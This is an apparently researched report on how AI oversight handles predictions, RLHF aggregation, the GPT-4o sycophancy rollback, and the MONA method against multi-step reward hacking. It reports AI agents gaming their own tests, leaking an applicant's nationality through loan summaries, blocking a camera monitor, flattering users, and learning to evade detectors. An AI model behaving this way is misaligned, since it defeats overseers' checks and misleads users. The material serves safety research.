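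The payoff in the A and B problem is not concave. If the agent picks A with probability q in both contexts, the payoff is 10q² + 6(1 − q)². This is 6 at q = 0 and 10 at q = 1 but only 4 halfway between, and small joint moves away from B lower it. An overseer who improves a policy gradually would therefore stay at B, even when adjusting both contexts at once.

It is harder to tell whether the theorem applies when one member's action affects what another observes, because the first may then act partly to send a signal. Yüksel and Saldi describe some cases where signalling has no use, such as when the later member already knows everything the earlier one knew. They add that it is generally difficult to establish whether a team problem has the shape the theorem requires.

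*The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (2023) shows that for a forgetful player, even finding a policy close to the best one can be computationally hard. Researchers therefore often look for a policy in which each decision is the best one given the rest of the policy, even though such a policy may be poor overall.

### Choices that somebody predicts

In 1983 the philosopher Gregory Kavka described a billionaire who offers you a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin will make you ill for a day but do no lasting harm. The billionaire can tell what you intend and will pay before the afternoon, and you keep the money even if you don't drink the toxin. By the afternoon, drinking can only make you ill, so you will have no reason to do it. You know this tonight, so it is hard to see how you could form the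 intention. Kavka concluded that we can't intend to do something just because the intention would be useful.

Suppose the billionaire makes the offer to an agent and inspects its program at midnight. If the program has the agent ask its overseer in the afternoon whether to drink the toxin, the overseer will tell it not to, and the billionaire can foresee this and pay nothing. An agent that carries out a fixed policy of drinking gets the million and a day's illness. A resolute chooser, who keeps to a plan despite later preferring something else, would drink for the same reason. But unlike the impatient overseer who wanted his 50 early, this overseer wants the same things throughout, namely to get the money and to avoid the illness.

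In another problem, known as counterfactual mugging, a reliable predictor called Omega tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, Omega asks you for $100. If it lands heads, Omega gives you $10,000, but only if it predicts that you would have paid after tails. Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth ½ × 10,000 − ½ × 100 = $4,950 and a policy of refusing is worth nothing. After tails, though, paying just costs you $100. Paying is the better policy as long as Omega predicts correctly more than 50.5% of the time.

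Demski described a third case in the discussion of *Policy Alignment*, his proposal to choose a machine's behaviour according to the human's own beliefs and preferences. A machine can take all or half of the money in a box. Omega puts in $1,000 only if it predicts that the machine will take half, and otherwise puts in $10.

| What the machine does | Amount in the box | What it gets |
|---|---|---|
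| Takes all | $10 | $10 |
| Takes half | $1,000 | $500 |

The machine's database contains a proof of what Omega does, so the machine knows the amount before it chooses. If it reasons from what it knows, it takes everything, because all of any amount is more than half, and it gets $10. With an unreliable Omega, taking half would still be the better policy if Omega were right at least 68% of the time.

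The splicing step in the earlier proof fails in each of these cases. In the mugging, refusing saves $100 in a branch with probability ½, so by the proof's reasoning, refusing is an improvement of $50 on average. But refusing also removes the $10,000 from the other branch, which costs $5,000 on average.

### Updateless decision theory

Updateless decision theory, proposed by Wei Dai, recommends paying Omega and taking half the money. An agent that follows it has fixed beliefs about how the world might be, including how the world depends on the agent's own policy, and doesn't revise them when it observes something. It chooses the policy that is best by those beliefs and uses the observation only to look up what the policy prescribes. An agent following the theory's first version chose one response at a time, and could fall into the trap of the two Bs.

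In his post on the driver, Wei Dai writes the journey as a short program that calls the agent's decision procedure once for each exit, with a random input each time. The procedure calculates that answering "exit" to a third of the possible inputs gives the highest average payoff, and it never has to estimate which exit it has reached. He asks why Aumann and colleagues didn't simply have the driver remember or recalculate the best plan. Their test is more complicated, and in other problems plans that are not the best can also pass it. If the driver can't randomize, no plan passes, although always continuing is clearly better than always leaving. In the comments, Wei Dai concedes that the updateless method, though it works, is not very satisfying as an account of what the driver should believe, because it doesn't use the probability of being at the first exit.

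Demski argues that an agent that never updates, though it sounds unable to learn, acts most of the time as if it had updated. If its response to some evidence has no effect in worlds where that evidence never appears, those worlds add the same amount to the value of every response. The agent can then ignore them, as an agent that had updated would.

The harder question is which beliefs to start from. Demski imagines a counterfactual mugging that depends on a digit of pi instead of a coin. The machine has had a million digits in memory since it started up, so it never doubted the outcome and refuses to pay. The human knows fewer than a hundred digits, thinks the odds were even, and wishes the machine would pay. If the machine instead starts from beliefs so broad that they contain almost nothing about our world, it might give weight to strange worlds and make bargains with their inhabitants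 that leave us worse off. Policy alignment starts from the human's beliefs, which avoids both results unless the human would approve of them.

### The case for the best policy and the case for the best act

People who favour following the best policy argue that it gets better results. Agents that take half the money leave with $500, while agents that take it all leave with $10. If you could bind yourself in advance, you would choose to pay Omega, and on this view you shouldn't need to be bound to do what you already know is best. Piccione and Rubinstein take a similar position on the driver, although they are unsure how to resolve the paradox. They call it a minimal principle of rationality that someone who has chosen the best plan need not check it again unless their information or tastes change, and they think committing to that plan is obviously the right norm.

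This position is harder to defend in the mugging, because someone who sees tails learns that they can't get the $10,000, whereas the driver learns nothing he didn't expect. Supporters of the best policy answer that it was chosen with this outcome in mind, and that accepting the loss after tails makes a larger gain after heads possible.

People who favour the best act reply that a choice can be judged only by what it can still affect. Once the money is in the box, leaving half of it behind doesn't put more in. They grant that agents who take half end up richer, but say that Omega rewards people for being willing to act irrationally. It can be rational to make yourself into such a person before Omega looks, even if taking half is still irrational.

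A commenter on *Policy Alignment* argued that a machine should use everything it knows. If it knows a million digits of pi, it should protect its user from a losing bet on one of them, just as it should buy the winning lottery ticket if it has worked out the numbers. Demski answered that he would endorse buying the ticket if he thought the machine's beliefs about lotteries were reliable, but not if he thought they were unreliable, however confident the machine was.

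The two sides disagree less about how to build an agent than about what it should do once built. If the overseer can fix the agent's policy before Omega makes its prediction, those who favor choosing the best act will also choose the policy that pays, because the choice then affects what Omega does. As Oesterheld notes, several writers have pointed out that agents following the standard theories of rational choice would want to modify themselves for this sort of reason. The dispute remains for predictions that Omega made before anyone could fix the policy, and for an overseer who keeps the right to answer questions as they arise, since Omega can predict those answers too.

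### When the agent and the overseer use different decision theories

An approval-directed agent adds a complication, because both the agent and the overseer have to reason about predictions. Oesterheld studied this using Newcomb's problem, in which the agent can take either an opaque box alone or both the opaque box and a transparent box holding $1,000. The opaque box holds $1 million if a predictor expected the agent to take only that box, and nothing otherwise. The predictor is right 90% of the time.

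Evidential decision theory evaluates an action by the outcome one should expect after learning that the agent took it. Taking one box is then worth 0.9 × $1 million = $900,000, and taking both is worth 0.1 × $1 million + $1,000 = $101,000. Causal decision theory counts only the action's effects. The action can't change what is in the opaque box, so taking both always yields $1,000 more than taking one.

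In Oesterheld's model, the agent tries to maximize the overseer's estimate of how well things have turned out. The decision theory that governs the agent's behaviour depends on what the overseer looks at.

| What the overseer scores by | Agent's theory | Overseer's theory | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|---|
| The money | Evidential | Either | Takes one box |
| The money | Causal | Either | Takes both |
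| The action alone | Either | Evidential | Takes one box |
| The action alone | Either | Causal | Takes both |

If the overseer sees how much money the agent has made, he learns nothing more about the outcome from the agent's action. The score then depends only on the money, and the agent uses its own decision theory to pursue it.

If the overseer sees only the action, he has to infer from it how much money the agent gets. An evidential overseer gives a high score for taking one box and a low score for taking both. Even a causal agent then takes one box, because its action causes the score. A causal overseer gives a slightly higher score for taking both, so even an evidential agent takes both.

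A causal overseer who sees only the action therefore has to choose between scoring the outcome accurately and getting the behaviour he wants. After the agent has taken one box, he agrees that it has probably made about $900,000. But scores that reflect this would train the agent to take one box, which he considers the wrong choice.

Oesterheld concludes that a designer who wants the overseer's decision theory to prevail over the agent's should have the overseer assign scores before seeing the results of an action. Christiano's version of the approval-directed agent, in which the overseer observes only the action, meets this condition. The scores are then less accurate, which may slow the agent's learning. If the overseer looks at both the action and its results, the designer has to make sure that the two decision theories agree.

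Oesterheld analyzes single decisions and leaves open whether his result extends to sequences. He notes that a single decision in his model could be the choice of a whole policy, but he deliberately doesn't address whether an agent should choose acts or policies. His result therefore doesn't settle the other cases in which somebody predicts the agent. He assumes that the overseer knows everything the agent knows. In the counterfactual mugging, an overseer who knows that the coin landed tails will score refusing higher than paying, whether the overseer uses evidential or causal decision theory. With Demski's box, an overseer who knows the amount will score taking everything higher than taking half. A designer who wanted to get the $500 by scoring actions would need an evidential overseer who doesn't know what is in the box.

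## Language models trained on approval of single responses

Oesterheld's overseer scores an agent's actions one at a time. Chatbot developers use a similar setup called reinforcement learning from human feedback.

1. People see a prompt, which may include an earlier conversation, and two possible responses. They pick the response they think is better.
2. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict these choices. It gives each response y to a prompt x a score r(x, y). If one response scores d higher than another, the predicted chance that a person prefers it is 1/(1 + e⁻ᵈ). Equal scores mean an even split, and a gap of 1 means that 73% of people prefer the higher-scoring response.
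3. The language model writes responses to many prompts, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely.

Developers usually add a penalty that keeps the model close to where it started. As Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, write the objective, training looks for the policy π that maximizes, for each prompt,

average of r(x, y) − (1/β) × KL(π ‖ π_base)

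Here π_base is the model before this training, and KL measures how far the probabilities of its responses have moved. A larger β weakens the penalty. The best policy multiplies each response's original probability by e^(β × r(x, y)), then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1.

For mathematics and programming, developers now mostly use automatic checks instead of a reward model. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas et al., 2026) argues that reward models remain valuable for tasks such as creative writing and counselling, where no program can check the answer.

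In this report's terms, the prompt is a context, the response is an action, and the language model is a policy. Raters give local endorsement by comparing actions in one context, and the reward model predicts the results of these comparisons. Training then treats each prompt and response as a complete episode. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that the prompts typically come from a dataset, so a response does not affect which prompt comes next.

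Other parts of the process are less local. Raters judge a response as a whole, and it can run to hundreds of words. The same network answers every prompt, so training on one prompt can change the answers to others, much as the absent-minded driver can't change what he does at one exit alone. Before a release, developers also compare whole models by testing them on large sets of prompts or trying them on some users. This comes closer to global endorsement, although nobody can review everything a model would do.

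### Telling bad ratings from bad aggregation

When a model trained this way behaves badly overall, the raters may have misjudged single responses. Or they may have judged each response correctly but would still reject what the responses add up to, and only this second case is a failure of aggregation.

A developer could find the source of the problem by asking the raters to judge the same responses again, with more time and expert help. If they now reject many of the responses, the individual ratings were wrong. If they stand by every rating but object when they read a whole transcript, or a large sample of the model's answers, the ratings failed to add up to a policy they endorse. The developer also has to compare the reward model's scores with people's ratings, since the ratings may be sound but the reward model may have learned them poorly.

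More careful raters can correct wrong ratings but not problems that no single response reveals. For example, a harmful project can consist of requests that each look harmless.

### Whole conversations

A response that looks best now can make the rest of a conversation go worse. *CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley et al., 2025) describes a simulated user who asks for a function that splits a text file into words. Without asking any questions, an ordinary model writes a complete function that also deletes punctuation and common words. A model trained by Wu and colleagues starts by asking what the user wants. A language model that judged helpfulness preferred the complete function, but the conversation that began with it never produced correct code.

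Wu and colleagues train a model to choose responses by their estimated effect on the whole conversation. To score a response, they simulate several ways the conversation could continue over the next few turns, with another language model playing a user who has a goal. They rate each resulting conversation for task success, brevity and how engaging it was, then average the ratings. This score is close to the action value Q from earlier, with the simulated user as the environment.

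They applied this method to Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, and tested it with simulated users on three tasks. In the first, the user wanted a document resembling one of 100 published articles. The second used 600 programming problems, and the third used 200 hard mathematics problems. The baselines were the original model and the same model with instructions to ask clarifying questions.

| Model | Documents (similarity to the article) | Programming (% passing tests) | Mathematics (% correct) |
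|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 32.2 | 9.3 | 11.0 |
| Original, told to ask questions | 35.0 | 11.0 | 12.5 |
| CollabLLM | 36.8 | 13.0 | 16.5 |

CollabLLM's task scores were on average 18.5% higher than the better baseline's. A language model also rated CollabLLM's conversations 46.3% more interactive, but that is less surprising because the training score included engagement.

Neither baseline was trained on next-response rewards, so the table doesn't show that looking ahead caused the improvement. A separate comparison on the document task is better evidence. Wu and colleagues trained some models on the same mixture of success, brevity and engagement, but scored only the immediate response. These models did worse than those whose scores covered one to three future turns.

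In a later test, 201 people each wrote a document with one of the three assistants over at least eight turns. User satisfaction was 17.6% higher with CollabLLM than with the original model, and people spent 10.4% less time. One person complained that the original model "just agreed with me on pretty much everything". CollabLLM had faults too, such as asking people to repeat information. On a separate set of questions, it asked for clarification on 53% of the ambiguous ones, up from 16% for the original model, but answered only 72% of the clear ones directly, down from 90%.

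Whether next-response training fails at aggregation here depends on what the rater was asked. If "helpful" means useful right now, the finished function deserved its higher rating, but always choosing the most useful response leads to a worse conversation, which is the same mistake as choosing Safe over Open. If the rating was supposed to cover the rest of the conversation, it was wrong. Either way, a better way of scoring single responses solves the problem, and CollabLLM still chooses its responses one at a time. Researchers could test which mistake human raters make by showing one group two responses and another group the same responses with the conversations that followed. If the second group prefers the opposite response, the original ratings left out the continuation.

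Later work suggests that scoring only the end of a conversation is also inadequate. *Implicit Turn-Wise Policy Optimization for Proactive User-LLM Interaction* (2026) reports that using the outcome to derive a score for each turn works better than using the outcome alone. Zhu, Cahn and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation*, found something similar with Ash, a mental health chatbot. They trained a model to predict how users would behave after each reply, then used it to pick the best of four candidate replies in simulated conversations.

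| What the choice of reply aimed at | Change in predicted chance that the user returns | Change in words per user message |
|---|---|---|
| The user returning | +0.78 points | +0.36 |
| The user agreeing with the chatbot | +1.47 points | −2.40 |
| A mixture of 26 signals | +1.54 points | −0.31 |

Optimizing directly for return visits achieved little, because a single reply has almost no visible effect on whether a user comes back days later. Optimizing for agreement did nearly as well as the mixture, but users wrote less and expressed less distress. Zhu and colleagues attribute the drop in distress to users disclosing less rather than feeling better. A long-term score can therefore also reward flattery.

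Zhu and colleagues trained a new version of the chatbot on the mixture and gave it to about 6,700 users for three weeks. The share of users still returning after a week was 2.6 percentage points higher than in a similar group using the old version. This is a real long-term effect, but users can keep returning to a chatbot without getting better.

Adding up ratings over a conversation doesn't help if the ratings are faulty. Baldo and colleagues trained a counselling model with a reward model based on psychologists' preferences. The reward kept rising, but the model's score on a separate test of counselling conversations peaked at 3.69 and then fell to 3.37. By the end, about 60% of its replies began with "Okay", up from almost none. A single reply that opens this way is harmless, so this looks like a failure of aggregation.

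But Baldo and colleagues also tried training on conversations with up to four replies, where the reward model scored each reply given the earlier ones. The test score again rose and then fell, and some of the same habits returned, such as packing several questions into one reply. A sound rater who can see a habit repeating can mark it down, so part of the fault lay in the scores given to individual replies.

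Baldo and colleagues got better results by having another language model read 32 responses at a time, look for habits that the reward model seemed to encourage, and write penalties for them. With these penalties, the counselling model trained on single replies finished at 3.80.

### Many users with the same question

A response can be good for the person who receives it and still be part of a pattern that nobody wants. Suppose a thousand people ask for a metaphor about time. The untrained model answers "time is a river" half the time and "time is a weaver" the other half. People like the river very slightly better, by a score of 0.1, which means that 52.5% of them prefer it. The formula for the best policy then gives these results:

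| β | Share of users who get the river |
|---|---|
| 1 | 52.5% |
| 10 | 73% |
| 50 | 99.3% |

With a large β, nearly everybody gets the river, even though every score was accurate and almost half of the raters preferred the weaver. Without the penalty, the model would give only the river, because a mixture of responses can never have a higher average score than the best response in it. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) argues that we wouldn't want a model to give only one response even if the scores captured human preferences perfectly.

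An overseer who wants variety has a preference about the whole policy, and scores for single responses can't express it, as with the reports to two offices. Showing the rater the conversation so far doesn't help, because that conversation doesn't include what the other 999 people received.

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, measured how similar real models' answers are. Their dataset, Infinity-Chat, contains 26,070 open-ended questions from real chats. They asked more than 70 models 100 of these questions, 50 times each, and report on 25 of the models in detail. To compare two answers, they converted each into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and calculated how similar the lists were, with a maximum score of 1.

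When one model answered the same question repeatedly, the average similarity of its answers was above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Between different models, the average similarity ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two models from the Qwen family produced word-for-word the same motto for a self-help page.

These figures are hard to interpret without knowing how similar varied answers would be. Jiang and colleagues report a similarity of 0.1 to 0.2 for answers to unrelated questions, but say this is only a reference for the scale. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) made a fairer comparison, using answers to the same question that expressed different ideas. These answers had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of the pairs were above 0.8. The pairs in *Artificial Hivemind* were above 0.8 two to three times as often, so they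 were still more similar, but by much less than the original comparison suggests.

The sameness is easier to see in the metaphors themselves. Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 newer models for a metaphor about time, and 80.5% of the 750 answers used a river. People have compared time to a river since antiquity, so this may not be a fault of the models. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers for comparison but suspected that language models had written most of them.

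Preference training is only one possible cause of the loss of variety in a model's outputs. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) followed the open model family Olmo 3 through its stages of training. One version lost 62% of its variety when it was trained to imitate example answers and another 4% when it was trained on preferences. In another version, the losses were 38% and 23%.

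The same study has the best evidence that individually good answers can lack variety as a set. Karouzos and colleagues had each model write 16 stories per prompt. By their measure, the original model's 16 stories amounted to about 6.9 different ones, and the fully trained models' stories to about 2.6. Yet a language model acting as judge preferred the trained models' stories in more than 97% of comparisons. If readers agree with the judge about single stories but would prefer the more varied set, this is a failure of aggregation.

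Baldo and colleagues trained a story-writing model whose stories got worse as well as more alike. By the end of training, almost all of them contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt, and the model's score on a separate writing test had fallen from 58.9 to 54.8. The drop in quality suggests that single stories were being scored wrongly.

Real reward models can make both mistakes at once. Jiang and colleagues collected 31,250 human ratings, 25 for each response or pair of responses, and found that reward model scores matched human ratings less closely when responses were of similar quality. If people rate the river and the weaver equally but the reward model scores the river 0.1 higher, training enlarges this false gap just as it would enlarge a real one.

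The ratings in Infinity-Chat cover single responses and pairs, so they can't show whether people would reject the pattern. Researchers could test this by asking the same people to rate single answers and then choose between two collections of a hundred answers, one more varied and the other with slightly higher ratings. If people chose the varied collection and stood by their single ratings, their judgments of single answers would not add up to their judgment of the whole collection.

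### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in its chatbot ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it flattered users. The update also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

The update combined several changes, including better use of memory, fresher data, and an added reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of individual responses. OpenAI says that each change "had looked beneficial individually", but that together they may have made the model more flattering by weakening the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

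For example, suppose an honest reply scores 1 on the main signal and 0 on the new signals, while a flattering reply scores 0.6 on the main signal and 0.7 on the new ones.

| Weight on the new signals | Honest reply | Flattering reply |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.6 |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.62 |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.64 |

Two changes that each add 0.2 to the weight would pass a test separately, but together they make flattery the better-scoring reply.

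In OpenAI's tests before the release, the model did well on standard sets of questions, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and went ahead because of the users' reaction. The release finished on April 25. Two days later, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and on April 28 it began restoring the earlier version.

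Afterward, OpenAI said it would add tests for flattery, give more weight to hands-on testing and let volunteers try some models before release. It also committed to blocking a launch over problems with a model's behaviour, even when the measurements look good.

According to OpenAI, design changes that were sound individually had a bad combined effect, but this doesn't show that sound ratings of individual responses did. There is good evidence that people overrate flattery even in a single reply. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, had 804 people imagine being in a conflict in which most observers thought they were at fault. Each person read one reply, which either took their side or didn't. Those whose reply took their side were 62% more convinced they were right and 28% less willing to repair the relationship, yet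 they rated the reply's quality 9% higher.

Reward models can learn the same bias. Shapira and colleagues took questions in which a user states a false belief and had public reward models score 64 replies that agreed and 64 that corrected the user. For 30% to 40% of the questions, the agreeing replies scored higher on average. Stronger optimization, which meant picking the highest-scoring reply from more candidates, amplified the bias already in the scores, so flattery increased on those questions and decreased on the others.

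Some of the harm may still build up over many replies. A little reassurance can be kind, but months of it may leave someone dependent on the chatbot or unable to take criticism. OpenAI said in its first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), that it "did not fully account for how users' interactions with ChatGPT evolve over time". To separate this cumulative harm from the harm done by individual replies, reviewers could judge replies from the withdrawn model one at a time and then read one user's chats over several weeks. If they objected only to the full record, their approval of each reply would not have added up to approval of the whole. In its account, OpenAI reports no such comparison.

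Judging the model as a whole didn't prevent the mistake either. The trial with users compared complete models, and its result favoured the flattering one. But OpenAI measures such trials partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, the same signal it had just added to the training, so the trial was likely to share the bias it was needed to detect.

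## What can go wrong when whole policies are optimized

Even an unbiased trial of the GPT-4o update could have shown only how some users reacted to some replies. Any overseer who ranks whole policies has the same problem, because nobody can check every context the agent might meet. Suppose an agent misbehaves in one context in 10,000. An overseer who reads 1,000 of its answers at random has about a 90% chance of finding nothing wrong. If the agent then answers a million requests, it will misbehave about 100 times.

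The overseer therefore has to rank policies using limited information, such as a summary, a sample of answers or a score for results. Any of these can be wrong about some policies, and a search for the best policy tends to find the overrated ones. Suppose a score is far too high for one policy in 1,000 and accurate for the rest. A search through 10 policies has about a 1% chance of including an overrated one, while a search through 10,000 almost certainly includes one and selects it because of the error. Ratings of single actions contain errors too, but each comparison involves far fewer options.

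### Objections to policy alignment

In *Policy Alignment*, Demski raises several objections to his own proposal, including that "the policy is too big". A machine may act on a huge stream of data, parts of which no human could interpret, and the human may never have thought of some of the possibilities that matter. Demski suggests that the machine choose among compact, abstract descriptions of its policy instead. For example, someone who can't review a million translations could still prefer "keep to the literal meaning" to "make it sound natural". He isn't fully satisfied with this answer, because a computer program is a compact description of a policy and can still be too hard for a human to understand. It is also unclear what would make a simplified description correct.

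Human beliefs may be a poor guide as well. Demski replies that they include beliefs about what to trust. If you think a forecasting program predicts the weather better than you do, you will want the machine to run that program and act on its output. The machine can then use knowledge you lack, as long as you would trust the source, but this doesn't help people who trust the wrong sources. Demski also concedes that human beliefs are probably inconsistent, so the machine has to work out which ones to count, much as a value learner has to separate real preferences from mistakes.

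In his earlier example, a machine favours a plan that its human expects to do harm. Suppose the plan is worth 100 if it works and −100 if it fails. The machine puts the chance of success at 90%, for an expected value of 80, while the human puts it at 20%, for an expected value of −60. Under policy alignment, the machine uses the human's estimate and does not carry out the plan.

This protection depends on the machine knowing what the human thinks. If it wrongly believes the human puts the chance of success at 60%, it calculates a value of 20 and carries out the plan. Demski accepts that his proposal can fail in this way, but he considers the danger smaller than in value learning, because a value learner goes ahead even when it knows the human disagrees.

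One commenter on the essay wanted a machine because it could achieve results he couldn't foresee, and saw no point in limiting it to actions he already favoured. Demski replied that the machine could still search more plans than a person could and report the best one. Another commenter doubted that it would report anything, because the human would approve of "tell me the right answer" but might see no reason to want the particular sentence the machine has to say. The human's approval therefore depends on how the machine describes what it is about to do. Demski thought the machine could still give the answer and offered to write up a proof.

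The machine could explain its reasoning first, but an explanation changes the human's beliefs. Another commenter pointed out that the machine would then be following a standard it can manipulate.

### Reward hacking in one step and in several

Reinforcement learning usually uses a total score in place of the overseer's ranking of policies. If the score differs from what the developers want, the agent may earn a high total through behaviour they would reject, which researchers call reward hacking. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) treats this as a structural consequence of optimizing imperfect scores with capable models, not a result of particular training choices.

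*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) divides reward hacking into two kinds. In single-step reward hacking, the agent takes an undesired action that earns a high reward, as when a chatbot flatters its user. In multi-step reward hacking, the agent follows an undesired strategy in which at least two steps are needed to earn a high total reward, and none of them is enough alone. For example, an agent might block a camera and then do something the camera would have stopped.

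Multi-step hacks can be much harder to notice than single-step ones because there are more sequences of actions than single actions, and early steps can undermine the evaluation of later ones. A long sequence can also lead to situations no human has seen before. The self-torturer drifted into a bad result by considering one step at a time, whereas training on total reward can produce a bad sequence because the sequence as a whole scores well. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) argues that if developers reward only the final state of a long task, nothing constrains the steps in between, and agents can discover shortcuts.

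The usual remedy for a reward hack is to change the reward once somebody notices the hack, which fails if nobody does. Penalizing whatever a monitor detects can make matters worse, because the agent may learn to continue the behaviour undetected. Farquhar and colleagues compare this to treating an infection with a weak antibiotic, which leaves the resistant bacteria alive.

### How MONA differs from ordinary reinforcement learning

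Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind wanted a training method that would not teach an agent such strategies even if the overseer could not recognize them. They called their method MONA, short for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. In *MONA*, a blog post about the paper, Farquhar, Lindner and Shah compare the behaviour that humans can evaluate to the area lit by a spotlight. Much other research tries to widen that area, while MONA tries to remove the agent's incentive to leave it.

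The two methods give the agent different objectives when it chooses an action aᵢ in context cᵢ:

| | Ordinary reinforcement learning | MONA |
|---|---|---|
| What the agent maximizes | r(cᵢ, aᵢ) + E[γ r(cᵢ₊₁, aᵢ₊₁) + γ² r(cᵢ₊₂, aᵢ₊₂) + …] | r(cᵢ, aᵢ) + approval(cᵢ, aᵢ) |
| How the future counts | Through the rewards that later steps bring | Through the overseer's forecast of how useful the action will be |

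Here r is the immediate reward and γ is the discount factor. Approval serves as a proxy for the later rewards, which the action value Q also takes into account, but the overseer has to judge the action without seeing its consequences.

Suppose an agent first writes tests for a program and then writes the program. The overseer can check whether the tests are correct but not whether they are thorough, so thorough tests and trivial ones both earn a reward of 0.1. The program then passes 70% of the tests if they are thorough and all of them if they are trivial.

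| Tests the agent writes | Score for the tests | Score for the program | Total, which ordinary training counts | What MONA counts when the agent writes the tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Trivial | 0.1 | 1 | 1.1 | 0.1 |

Ordinary training teaches the agent to write trivial tests. Under MONA, the agent has no reason to prefer them, since trivial and nontrivial tests both earn 0.1 at that step. The reward at the next step includes the program's score, so the agent still learns to write programs that pass.

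Scoring every step does not prevent hacking if the agent maximizes the sum of the scores. *Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026) establishes when maximizing such a sum still leads to the best outcome. Every action that is best by the sum must also be best by the outcome reward. Scores that judge each step locally can violate this condition. The result also assumes the outcome reward is correct. In the example, the outcome reward is itself faulty, and an agent that maximized it perfectly would write trivial tests.

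### What each agent has an incentive to control

Farquhar and colleagues use a causal influence diagram, in which arrows run from each variable to the variables it affects, to prove a theorem about this difference. They rely on an earlier result by Tom Everitt and others, which says that an agent has an incentive to control a variable exactly when the arrows lead from its decision to that variable and on to something it is trying to maximize.

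In ordinary reinforcement learning, an action affects the next situation and, through it, every later one. Each situation affects a reward that counts toward the agent's total, so the agent has an incentive to control all later situations and rewards. In the programming example, this gives it an incentive to control the tests that will determine its score.

Under MONA, the agent maximizes only the current reward and the current approval. Its action still affects later situations, but no arrows lead from those situations to the current reward or approval. It therefore has an incentive to control the immediate result of its action, the current reward and the current approval, but nothing later.

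Because the agent has an incentive to control the current approval, it still has an incentive to mislead the overseer about the action under review. But it has no incentive to act now to get a higher score later.

### Writing tests and then code

The first experiment followed the programming example. Gemini 1.5 Flash, a language model, wrote ten tests for each problem and then wrote code to pass them. Another copy of the model scored the tests for validity and correctness but ignored how much of the problem they covered. The code's score was the share of tests it passed, minus a penalty for length. Farquhar and colleagues measured real performance with separate, higher-quality tests that did not affect training. They ran each method ten times with different random seeds.

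Both agents received the same scores. They differed only in whether the score for the code could influence how the agent learned to write tests.

The ordinary agent earned more training reward than the MONA agent but did worse on the separate tests. In one problem, the agents had to write a function that sorts a list of numbers. After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent wrote the same test ten times, using an already sorted list, and then wrote a function that returned the list unchanged. The MONA agent's function sorted the list. Both agents had tried multi-step hacks during training, but only the ordinary agent learned to keep using them.

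The setup was somewhat artificial because Gemini was already good at problems like these, so the researchers told it to act as a bad programmer to leave room for improvement. Without that instruction, the ordinary agent still learned to hack, but the MONA agent learned nothing new. MONA's scores also didn't reward covering more of the problem, so the better tests probably came partly from the model's existing habits, and a model that already wrote trivial tests would have had little incentive to stop.

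### Loan decisions

In the second experiment, the same language model reviewed invented loan applications. It first wrote a summary that was supposed to leave out the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected the application from the summary alone. Another model penalized any mention of nationality in the summary. The decision earned a reward of 1 if it matched the label in the data and −1 if it didn't.

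Farquhar and colleagues built the data so that nationality predicted the label 100% of the time and the applicant's cash flow (income minus expenses) predicted it 70% of the time. An agent that used only cash flow could average a reward of 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × (−1) = 0.4, while one that used nationality could average 1. They wanted the agent to use only cash flow, despite the lower reward, because they regarded decisions based on nationality as unfair.

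The two agents differed as expected in all five runs of each method. The MONA agent scored about 0.4, while the ordinary agent scored nearly 1, which it could not have done without using nationality. To confirm the cause, the researchers changed the nationality on each application and kept everything else the same, including the label. Only the ordinary agent's score fell sharply, because its summaries had carried nationality to the final decision.

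This hack counts as a multi-step hack only if the agent's two steps work together. To check, Farquhar and colleagues gave the summaries to an untrained copy of the model and let it make the decisions. Early in training, the ordinary agent had little advantage over this copy, so most of the hack was in the summary. The agent's advantage grew later, which suggests it had learned to use the two steps together.

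### Blocking a camera

Language models were too cumbersome for experiments with many steps, so the third experiment used a small grid with two boxes and a hole. The agent is supposed to push one box into the hole. A camera monitors the hole and ends the episode when it detects a box going in. If the agent blocks the camera's view with a box, it can then push both boxes in.

The agent gets 1 for each box and loses 0.01 for each move, with a limit of 50 moves. Pushing in both boxes therefore earns at least 2 − 0.5 = 1.5, while pushing in one earns less than 1. An agent that maximizes total reward should block the camera whenever it can push both boxes in within the limit.

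To simulate approval, Farquhar and colleagues calculated the value of each situation under a policy that did the task as intended. They added random noise to imitate an overseer's errors and varied how many steps ahead the agent optimized. With accurate approval, an agent that looked only one step ahead did the task properly. The further ahead the agent looked, the more likely it was to block the camera.

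An agent that looked one step ahead did the task properly less often when approval was noisier. A longer horizon made up for this because the agent could find its own way to the hole. Even with a lot of noise, some horizon gave good results without any hacking. With no approval at all, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task but hacked less than with very noisy approval. When the researchers changed the grid so that blocking the camera took more boxes, the agent could look further ahead before it began to hack. A designer would have trouble using this, since nobody knows in advance how complicated the simplest hack is.

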